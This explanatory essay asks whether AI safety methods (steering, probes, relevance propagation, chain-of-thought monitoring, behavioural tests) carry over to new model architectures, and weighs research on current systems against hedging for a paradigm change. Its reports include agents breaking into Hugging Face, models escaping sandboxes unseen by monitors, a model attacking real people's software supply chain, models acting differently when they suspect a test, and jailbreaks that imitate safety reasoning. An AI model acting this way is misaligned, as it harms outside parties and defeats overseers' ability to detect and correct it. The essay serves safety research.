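LLMs read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many.

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read, called its state, and updates it after each token. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so computation grows only in proportion to the length, but the network has to discard information as it goes. Older recurrent networks were also slow to train because they had to process a passage one token at a time. Mamba and RWKV, two recent recurrent designs, avoid this by restricting how the state can change.

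Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, give the core of Mamba as two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets how much of the new input enters, and C sets what the network reads out. In Mamba all three depend on the current input, so the network can keep a name and ignore a filler word. Suppose the state is a single number, and one token sets it to 1. If nothing else enters over the next twenty tokens, the state shrinks to about 0.12 when A is 0.9 and stays at 1 when A is 1.

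Recurrent models and transformers also have a lot in common. Developers train both to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Both are stacks of layers, and each layer adds its result to a list of numbers called the residual stream:

r_(n+1) = r_n + F_n(r_n)

where r_n is the residual stream on entering layer n and F_n is whatever that layer computes. A tool that only reads or changes r should work in much the same way whether F contains attention or a recurrent state.

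### Three transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tested this with three tools on models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

| Tool | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Mamba 2.8B, RWKV-v5 7B | BTLM 3B, Llama 2 7B |
| Tuned lens | Mamba (three sizes), RWKV-v4 3B | Pythia |
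| Probes for misreported answers | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |

The fairest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM, because they are similar in size and were trained on the same text. For the steering tests, Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned both models for chat in the same way.

**Steering vectors.** A steering vector is the pattern that researchers add in activation steering. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting correction. One question asks whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang. For each behaviour they calculated

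v = average of r when the answer shows the behaviour − average of r when it does not

and then added a multiple of v, usually between −3 and 3, to the residual stream.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little or no effect on sycophancy in either model. Among the larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more predictably. Strengthening the vector in Llama 2 sometimes reversed its effect.

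A gap of 0.05 is too small to show that Mamba is harder to steer. Each figure is the largest effect found at any layer, and the two figures are for different behaviours. But the results are evidence against Paulo and colleagues' original guess that recurrent models would be easier to steer because they compress everything into one state.

Paulo and colleagues also invented state steering, a version for recurrent models that applies the same subtraction to the state instead of the residual stream. It worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Using both kinds of steering together was usually slightly more effective than using one, but the effects were not additive, probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state. State steering can also be applied just once, before the model starts its answer. When they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's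 state and asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. This example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often the method works, but it does show that a new design can offer researchers new ways to intervene.

**The tuned lens.** This tool shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The simplest version, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and converts the residual stream straight into a prediction. The tuned lens first applies a small correction, trained separately for each layer:

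prediction at layer n = decode(M_n r_n + b_n)

where M_n and b_n are the correction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

The main difference was in Mamba's early layers, where the lens returned the token the model had just read instead of the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same table of numbers to read and write tokens. Some transformers also use one table for both, so the difference probably has little to do with recurrence.

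**Probes for misreported answers.** Paulo and colleagues tested whether linear probes could recover the right answer from a model that had learned to give a wrong one. They trained copies of each model on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained the probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob.

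The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
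| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM in the fourth row, but the eleven task scores in its appendix average 0.71, so 0.52 looks like a copying error. With 0.71 in its place, Mamba's lead is never more than 0.07.

The probes also failed on the same tasks in both models. Logistic regression scored 0.97 in Mamba and 0.96 in BTLM on judging the sentiment of a text, but it did no better than guessing on squaring numbers in either model. Paulo and colleagues also tried an alarm that flags internal activity unlike the activity behind Alice's easy answers. It scored slightly lower in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

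All three tools worked, but the change of design was small. Both kinds of model are neural networks that learned from text to predict the next token, and both have a residual stream. Success in moving from BTLM to Mamba is therefore weak evidence that the tools would work on a system that learns in some other way. Paulo and colleagues also left out tools that trace a model's calculation step by step, which depend much more on the model's parts.

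Only the procedure transferred, so researchers still had to calculate new vectors and train new probes for each model, as they would for another transformer. A list of dangerous directions found inside Llama 2 would be useless for monitoring Mamba.

### Tools that needed new equations

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a tool for finding which input words led to a model's output. It starts with the output score and passes credit backwards through the layers to those words. The total credit should stay the same along the way, so if the output score is 5, the words' credits should add up to 5.

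Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that a basic version breaks this rule in three components of Mamba. The simplest case is a gate, which multiplies two numbers. Suppose it multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The basic method multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, giving 2 × 3 = 6 for the first input and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. The total credit is 12, twice what it should be. The researchers correct this by treating half of the output as a constant, which halves the credit. They derived similar corrections for the other two components.

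The corrected method explained Mamba's decisions better than the alternatives tested. On a negative film review, it gave most of the credit to the words "so" and "disgusting", while several other methods spread the credit more widely. The uncorrected method had produced plausible but wrong scores without crashing or giving any warning. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies an old safety tool to a new model and assumes that it works because it runs without errors.

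Tools that read attention patterns need a different kind of repair, since Mamba has no attention. But researchers can expand its equations to recover something similar. For the third token in a text,

y_3 = C_3 (A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3)

so C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 measures how much the first token contributes to the output at the third. *LaTIM* (2025) reformulates two versions of Mamba along these lines, which lets researchers adapt an attention-based method to them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues warn that explanations based on attention are often unreliable, and a translation into attention inherits that weakness.

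Evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is thinner. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) applied them to a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a Pythia transformer with 70 million. It found no sign that the two models represented text in systematically different ways, although some of Mamba's neurons mixed unrelated formatting features that Pythia kept apart. Both models are tiny by current standards. SAEs have also missed most of the known features in artificial data, so a match between two sets of SAE features is weak evidence that the models work alike.

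Some researchers now develop methods directly for the new design. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a steering method built for Mamba that also worked on other state space models. It is unclear whether the method would work on other kinds of model, so tools for recurrent models may be as specialised as tools for transformers.

### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

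A smaller design change can cause more trouble than the move to Mamba. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many small networks, or experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Many current LLMs are transformers of this kind. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how the router interferes with activation patching. In this technique, researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. The copied activity may also make later routers choose different experts, so researchers can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the copied activity or the new experts.

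The number of possible routes also makes it much harder to search for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. A router that picks 8 experts out of 256 has about 400 trillion choices at each layer.

Diffusion language models cause a different problem because they fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Many interpretability experiments use the next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request, as a sign of what the model is about to do. Barez and colleagues note that many existing techniques therefore don't apply directly to diffusion models, even if the network inside is a transformer.

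An idea can survive even when the technique has to change. Research on circuits began with convolutional networks that recognise images and later moved to transformers. The techniques researchers developed for attention can't simply be applied to those earlier networks.

| Tool | Tried or considered on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Mamba, RWKV | Ran unchanged, with somewhat smaller effects |
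| Tuned lens | Mamba, RWKV | Ran unchanged |
| Probes | Mamba | Ran unchanged, with similar scores |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mamba | Ran on a very small model |
| Relevance propagation | Mamba | Gave wrong credit until researchers corrected three components |
| Attention-based explanations | Mamba | Needed rewritten equations |
| Activation patching | Mixture-of-experts models | Runs, but the cause of a change is unclear |
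| Reading behaviour from the next token | Diffusion models | No direct equivalent |

### Why reading the chain of thought depends on the design

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and chain of thought. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

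Such monitoring is useful partly because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, each building on the last, the model has to write out an intermediate result and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as written text.

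For a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers. The table uses an invented model with 60 layers that runs 1,000 times, and counts each layer as one step.

| Design | Longest run of hidden steps |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after each run | 60 |
| Repeats its layers four times before writing each token | 240 |
| Feeds its internal activity back in and writes nothing until the end | 60,000 |

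The last row is an example of latent reasoning. Researchers have built experimental models that reason this way, but Davies and Bearman report no confirmed case among the most advanced commercial models. Mamba also carries information between tokens without writing it out, but the restrictions that make it fast to train limit what it can do with that information. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that models like Mamba face much the same limit as transformers on problems that need many sequential steps.

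The measure gives a ceiling on how much reasoning a model could hide, though it may hide far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts models probably have a lower ceiling than ordinary transformers, although these models are harder to analyse by patching. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that a diffusion version of Google's Gemma model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. It also warns that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome, could make later models much harder to read.

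A company could also build a latent reasoning model that disguises its internal activity as ordinary words. If all text counted as interpretable, the model's measured opaque serial depth would be too low. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a stricter definition meant to close this loophole.

These worries became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The press reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, the design in the second row of the table, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a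 strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes.

Even a model that has to write out its reasoning may not write what a monitor needs. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for successful monitoring:

- The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning.
- People can read it.
- It matches the calculation that the model actually performs.
- The monitor recognises signs of harm in it.
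- It reveals more than the model's actions alone.

The transformer's design helps mainly with the first. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring failed even in tasks where models needed their written reasoning. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a large model would conceal something dangerous.

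Training can help with some of the other conditions. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models to write reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour, and the reasoning became more informative. The researchers do not yet know how well this holds up under further training or when a model tries to evade the monitor. A model that can do the whole task without writing anything also has less need to put useful information in its chain of thought.

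If the chain of thought stops being useful, a monitor can still watch what the model does. AISI tested this by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The models included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so watching actions remains useful, but it doesn't fully replace readable reasoning.

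### Did safety training survive the move to reasoning models?

When developers turned chat models into reasoning models, they changed the training much more than the architecture. The change therefore tests fairly directly whether safety training lasts.

In September 2024, OpenAI reported encouraging first results. Its reasoning model o1-preview responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult jailbreaks and borderline requests, compared with 71% for its chat model GPT-4o. But OpenAI had gone beyond the earlier safety training by teaching its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and training them to think about those rules before answering.

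Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are a better test of what happens without that extra work. In January 2025 it released several models made by further training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained written-out reasoning. One started as Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning models were less safe than the safety-trained models they came from. This fits a 2023 finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that even harmless further training could weaken a model's refusals.

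Written reasoning also gave attackers something new to exploit. In 2025, Martin Kuo and colleagues wrote prompts that imitated the reasoning a model uses to decide that a request is acceptable. In their tests, these prompts cut refusal rates from 98% to under 2%.

So safety training methods carried over to reasoning models, but the safety of a particular model did not carry over reliably. Developers had to train for it again and look for new kinds of attack. Safety may also not carry over reliably from chatting to acting. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would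 harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

### Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

A behavioural test records what a system does in a given situation. Researchers don't need access to the system's internal activity, so they can run the same test on a transformer, a recurrent model or a system with no neural network, as long as it can handle the inputs. But researchers want to know how the system will behave in real use, and the test shows that only if the system behaves the same way in both settings.

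This assumption now looks doubtful for the most advanced models. 凤凰网 reports that in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and an AI judge scored whether that awareness had influenced a specific choice. The judge found such influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude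 models. On the website LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure

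0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, the true rate in use will be

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

The test would then understate the problem almost sixfold. But tests could also overstate the danger if a model behaves worse in them because it treats them as simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. A model that wrongly decides during a test that its victims are simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

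The awareness problem arises from models' abilities, so a new design with the same abilities would probably have it too. But the best remedies so far depend on the design. For example, Anthropic's check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on steering, which researchers could not use on a new kind of system if they had only behavioural tests for it.

### How much of the architecture does each method assume?

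The table orders the methods by how much they assume about a system's design, from least to most. This order is a judgement, because no study has tested all of them on the same set of models.

| Rank | Method | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behavioural tests | Testers can judge the system's outputs | Run on almost any system, but test awareness can change the result |
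| 2 | Monitoring actions | A monitor can see and understand what the system does | Still useful, but recent models evade it more often |
| 3 | Safety training | The system learns from examples or feedback | Method carried over to reasoning models, but developers had to repeat it |
| 4 | Probes and steering vectors | Simple patterns in internal activity match concepts or behaviours | Both worked on Mamba, and steering also worked on RWKV |
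| 5 | Sparse autoencoders | As above, and only a few concepts are active at once | Little evidence outside transformers |
| 6 | Tuned lens | Layers gradually refine a prediction of the next token | Worked on Mamba and RWKV |
| 7 | Reading the chain of thought | Long reasoning has to pass through text that people can follow | Became less reliable in GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 | Attribution and circuit tools | Researchers know how each component works | Needed repairs for Mamba and are harder to use on mixtures of experts |

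Methods near the bottom are more likely to stop working after a design change, but they are not necessarily the hardest to replace. Researchers corrected relevance propagation for Mamba within about a year of the model's release. If a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, a similar fix may not exist, because the text would no longer contain the information a monitor reads. Monitoring would then have to rely on the model's actions or on tools that read its internal activity.

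The ranking is also a poor guide to how informative a method is. Behavioural tests require the fewest assumptions about a system partly because they don't show why it acted as it did.

Repairs also depend on what companies disclose. Mamba's designers published its equations, so anyone could work out where a tool would fail. Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and to relevant details of a model's architecture. Without those details, outside researchers can't calculate how many hidden steps GPT-6 Astra can take before it writes a token.

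## Should safety researchers build for current systems or hedge against their replacement?

Work on current systems looks better if dangerous AI is likely within about five years, while work that depends less on how an AI is built looks better if it is a decade or more away. The five-year figure comes from a simple model with guessed inputs, so it is much weaker evidence than the paper counts or the transfer experiments. AI systems that do research make the choice harder, because they shorten the time available and may bring the next change of method sooner.

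### Horse manure and the paradigmatic gap

In 2018, after a workshop on AI safety, Jon Gauthier described his worry about a paradigmatic gap. Even if safety researchers finished their work in time, the problem they had studied might have disappeared with the old technology, or their solution might not suit the new one. This concern differed from the debate about timing, in which sceptics at the time often asked why anyone should work on dangers that were decades away, and safety researchers replied that the solutions might take decades too.

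Gauthier used horses to illustrate both possibilities. New York had more than 100,000 of them in the 1890s. Their manure dried into dust and drew flies that spread typhoid, and owners left dead horses in the street. Restricting horses would have stalled the city's growth, so a sensible engineer would have worked on removing the waste. Cars then made the problem irrelevant. Collisions continued after cars replaced horses, but today's stop lights and airbags are nothing like the old precautions against runaway horses.

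The story is a poor argument for waiting. Street cleaners helped people for as long as horses filled the streets, and Grubler estimates that cars took twelve years to replace the horses. Similarly, a test that stops an LLM from causing harm next year is useful even if nobody uses LLMs in ten years. Cars spread because they were fast and increasingly cheap, and they happened to leave no manure. A new kind of AI might also happen to remove a safety problem, or it might make the problem worse.

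The choice also depends on whether a problem would disappear along with current systems. Replacing horses with cars removed manure from the streets, but vehicles still hit people. The central problem of alignment, getting a capable system to do what its designers intend, seems closer to collisions, because any system that pursues goals could pursue the wrong ones. Misleading chains of thought are closer to manure. They would stop being a problem if models stopped writing out their reasoning, though people would still need some way to oversee the models. Some solutions also outlast the technology they were made for. The rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road is older than the car and still prevents crashes.

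The analogy also poses a problem for hedging. Gauthier points out that nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen the safety problems of cars, let alone solved them. Even an engineer who correctly doubted that horses would last wouldn't have known what to work on instead.

Gauthier listed features of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, gradient-based training, and the separation between training a system and using it, and expected most of them to become obsolete within decades. He argued that specifying rewards for complicated goals, then a popular safety problem, would matter only if several of these features lasted. Eight years later, developers still use reinforcement learning and gradients, and they still struggle to specify rewards. LLM agents lack at least one feature on the list, since nobody specifies in advance what each of their actions will do. Eight years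 is too short to test a prediction about decades, and Gauthier admitted that he found it hard to estimate the probability of a change.

### The case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano had already given the main reply in 2016. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build human-level AI without any new ideas about how intelligence works. He argued that they would not know how to align such a system, and that waiting would teach them little of use. He therefore wanted most alignment researchers to work on this case, which he called prosaic.

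One of his arguments puts a limit on how much ignorance about future AI can cost. Suppose alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as the system's architecture, and the likeliest possibility has a 25% chance of being right. Researchers who simply bet on it do useful work one time in four. Knowing the answer in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is

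greatest possible gain from knowing = 1 / (probability of the likeliest possibility)

This limit is reassuring only if one possibility is fairly likely. If the most likely one has a 2% chance, the limit is fifty. But Christiano expected the most important details to be large architectural choices, with only a few serious options.

His other argument concerns timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth about ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because less research will have accumulated by then. Suppose the chance of such an early arrival is only 20%. Early arrival then accounts for

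(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 71%

of the expected value of research done now. If AI does arrive early, developers are also more likely to have built it with familiar methods. Researchers can therefore believe that today's methods will probably be replaced and still do more good by assuming that they won't be. The argument depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Christiano offered as a rough heuristic.

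LLMs have turned out fairly close to what he described, since developers built them largely by giving known algorithms more data and computing power. But he expected powerful AI to learn mainly by reinforcement, whereas LLMs learned most of what they know by predicting text. His work on preference learning still transferred to them.

Some MIRI researchers thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align. Christiano answered that nobody had strong evidence for this, and that such evidence would be very valuable, because it would show that people had to coordinate to avoid disaster.

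### Direct and indirect transfer from LLMs

A more recent post on the Alignment Forum makes the opposite assumption, that the first AI capable of taking over the world will not be an LLM, and examines whether safety research on LLMs would still reduce the danger. The alternatives it considers include hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, systems that learn to act before they learn much about the world, and systems that other AIs build piece by piece.

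The post describes two routes. In the first, direct transfer, researchers apply a method, test or finding to the new system. Behavioural tests and the software that runs them should work with little change. Researchers could also repeat many experiments, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether investigators can find it. According to the post, there is reason for optimism even about tools that break a model's activity into a few active parts, such as sparse autoencoders, because any general AI needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task, and different AIs may learn similar ways of representing the same world.

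In indirect transfer, people use safer LLMs to help build, study or oversee the system that replaces them. A trustworthy LLM could monitor the new system and help researchers examine it, while one that sabotages its successor's training could pass on its own faults. Indirect transfer could work even if no safety technique applied directly to the new system.

The post concedes several limits. Research on chains of thought would transfer badly to a system that doesn't write any. A new kind of AI might also generalise differently, so a test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about the new system. Better-behaved LLMs could speed up work on more dangerous AI. For indirect transfer, LLMs must avoid sabotage and also try hard on tasks that people can't easily check, without claiming success too soon.

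These arguments show that LLM safety research could keep some value, but not how much. They also don't show whether other research would be worth more, a comparison the post explicitly leaves aside. The post assumes that developers can train the new AI to do specific things, and that it is not vastly more capable than people. The best measurements of direct transfer were made on Mamba and RWKV, which are much closer to transformers than the alternatives in the post are, and there has been no comparable test of indirect transfer.

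### Principles that outlast a paradigm

John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, advised people in 2022 to look for principles simple and general enough to survive a change of method. As an example of such a principle, he pointed to a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, which connects each symmetry in the laws of physics with a quantity that never changes. For example, if the laws stay the same over time, energy is conserved. Noether proved this for classical physics, and the principle still held in quantum mechanics even though her proof did not carry over.

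Wentworth has looked for something similar in information theory. One of his results is that when messages are passed over a long enough distance, each piece of information is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of this to hold even if researchers later define "information" and "distance" differently.

Wentworth thinks there are too many possible next paradigms to start working on one straight away, and that general principles help to narrow them down. He also thinks people overestimate how long they can ignore the next paradigm. The start-ups where he worked usually had about two years to show results. Programmers replaced most of the code within one year, but what they learned about their users lasted longer.

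He expected the next AI paradigm in less than five years. Nearly five years have passed, and whether he was right depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Developers have learned to train LLMs to reason at length, but nearly all leading models are still transformers.

Wentworth cited Chris Olah's research on image networks as work that did not last. It seemed to Wentworth that Olah's team started again from "roughly square zero" when it turned to transformers. A commenter objected that the idea of circuits had transferred well, and that the team's earlier experience probably explained its quick progress. Both could be right, since the ideas and skills carried over better than the particular findings.

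Lasting principles are hard to recognise in advance. Wentworth mostly recommends trusting one's instincts, and Noether's theorem is a success chosen with hindsight. A principle can also last without being much use, as MIRI's early results on idealised agents have.

### Do people need these principles before AI takes over the research?

Wentworth later argued about this online with another safety researcher. Wentworth thought it was obvious that AI methods would change at least once before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The other researcher thought a change was likely by then, but not necessarily before AI could take over all technical and strategic work from humans.

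Wentworth replied that the order should not matter. An AI researcher might produce "slop", work that looks fine on a quick reading but is wrong. If people don't understand what makes a safety method survive a paradigm change, they won't notice when an AI's proposals lack it, and the mistake could be fatal.

Wentworth's opponent thought people could judge the AI instead of each piece of its research. They might test its judgement on other questions and hand over the work once it had proved reliable, much as they might trust another group of people. The opponent thought that, with careful use of current methods, the risk from handing over to superintelligence could fall to perhaps 25%, or considerably lower, but Wentworth found that very hard to believe.

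The two sides disagree mainly about whether an LLM's good judgement on questions people can check is evidence of good judgement on questions they can't. If it is, researchers can concentrate on making LLMs trustworthy and leave later paradigms to those models. If it isn't, some people need to work out the principles first. The two sides therefore also disagree about how far anyone can rely on indirect transfer.

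### Why early work is less well aimed

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives a broader reason, which he calls nearsightedness, to be wary of early specialised work. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who works on it now may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

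Other kinds of work, such as choosing a better direction for a field or training and recruiting people, are worth more if done early. An hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentions serial depth, the reason for starting early that he was least certain about. Some research has stages that must be finished in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra people can't speed them up much.

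The figure of a tenth is Ord's guess, and it covers many kinds of mistake besides betting on the wrong technology. He made it when AI seemed further off. The median expert in a survey he cited gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his own median for transformative AI at 2038, only 12 years ahead, so the penalty for working early should have shrunk.

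But his range is extremely wide, with an 80% chance that transformative AI is between 3 and 100 years away. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. In case it arrives later, he advises less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the details of today's world, pointing out that there were no LLMs or transformers nine years ago. He advises more enthusiasm for things that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

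### If AI comes from another kind of system

Most of these writers treat a change of method as a possibility to plan for, but Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects one. He believes LLMs will never become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm that resembles the human brain. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that lets people do things evolution can't have prepared them for, such as building rockets. Nobody yet knows how it works, so in his view a powerful algorithm remains to be discovered.

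His estimates are far from those of most safety researchers. He thinks someone could train such an AI to human level on about one gaming graphics card, and that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. In calendar time, that would be at most two years and possibly less than a week. He expects such AI to arrive in 5 to 25 years.

If Byrnes is right, safety researchers can't wait until after the breakthrough to respond, as they did with AlexNet. They responded much faster to reasoning models, partly because they had access to o1, but Byrnes expects the new AI to become superintelligent before its developers release it. He therefore wants people to prepare while the new approach still looks obscure, which is why he studies the brain.

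Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. A reply to *Foom and doom 1* on LessWrong argues that people expect advanced AI soon largely because LLMs have succeeded. Without that success, it argues, there is no strong reason to expect a much better approach within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm. Another critic expects a new approach to take six months to a few years, possibly a decade, to become superintelligent, which would leave more time to respond.

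Byrnes's research is a hedge against LLMs being replaced, but it is useful mainly if the next AI resembles a brain. If developers instead combine LLMs with symbolic programs, much of it could be as poorly suited to those systems as work on LLM chains of thought.

### A break-even model

A small calculation shows what these arguments have to settle. Let work on current systems be worth 1 if no change of method comes before the research is needed, and τ if one does. Let work that does not depend on the paradigm be worth w in either case. If p is the probability of a change, the expected value of current-system work is

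(1 − p) × 1 + p × τ = 1 − p(1 − τ)

This is greater than w when

p < (1 − w) / (1 − τ)

Suppose paradigm-independent work is worth 60% as much as current-system work when nothing changes (w = 0.6), and current-system work keeps 30% of its value after a change (τ = 0.3). Work on current systems is then the better choice if the chance of a change is below the threshold of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%.

The next step is to estimate p. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so the average gap between these changes is six years. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the probability of at least one within T years is

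p = 1 − e^(−T/6)

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) offers an alternative based on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. Transformers are nine years old, so Alexander expects a change as large as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance within three. Both figures fit the formula p = T / (T + 9), where p is the probability of such a change within T years.

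| Years until the research is needed | p, with a change every six years on average | Value of current-system work | p, by Lindy's law | Value of current-system work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Paradigm-independent work has a constant value of 0.60. If the paradigm changes every six years, current-system work becomes less valuable than that after about five years. Under Lindy's law, current-system work remains more valuable for twelve years.

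Every input is a guess, since nobody has measured w or τ and the six-year average comes from three events chosen with hindsight. The inputs also affect one another, because larger changes are rarer and leave fewer safety methods usable. One of the three events, the move to reasoning models, left most safety methods working, so its τ was probably much higher than 0.3. A low τ is better paired with Lindy's law applied to changes as large as the transformer.

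The threshold for p depends strongly on the guesses:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.86 | Current-system work always wins |
| w = 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| w = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

If τ is at least as large as w, work on current systems is the better choice no matter how likely a change is. Someone who thinks paradigm-independent research has achieved little and most LLM safety work would transfer therefore doesn't need to forecast a change.

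The model leaves out several things that could reverse the answer:

- **Stakes.** Safety research may matter more after a change. If it matters three times as much, as someone who shares Byrnes's fears might think, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.31.
- **Benefits along the way.** Current-system work can prevent harm before the change arrives, which counts in its favour.
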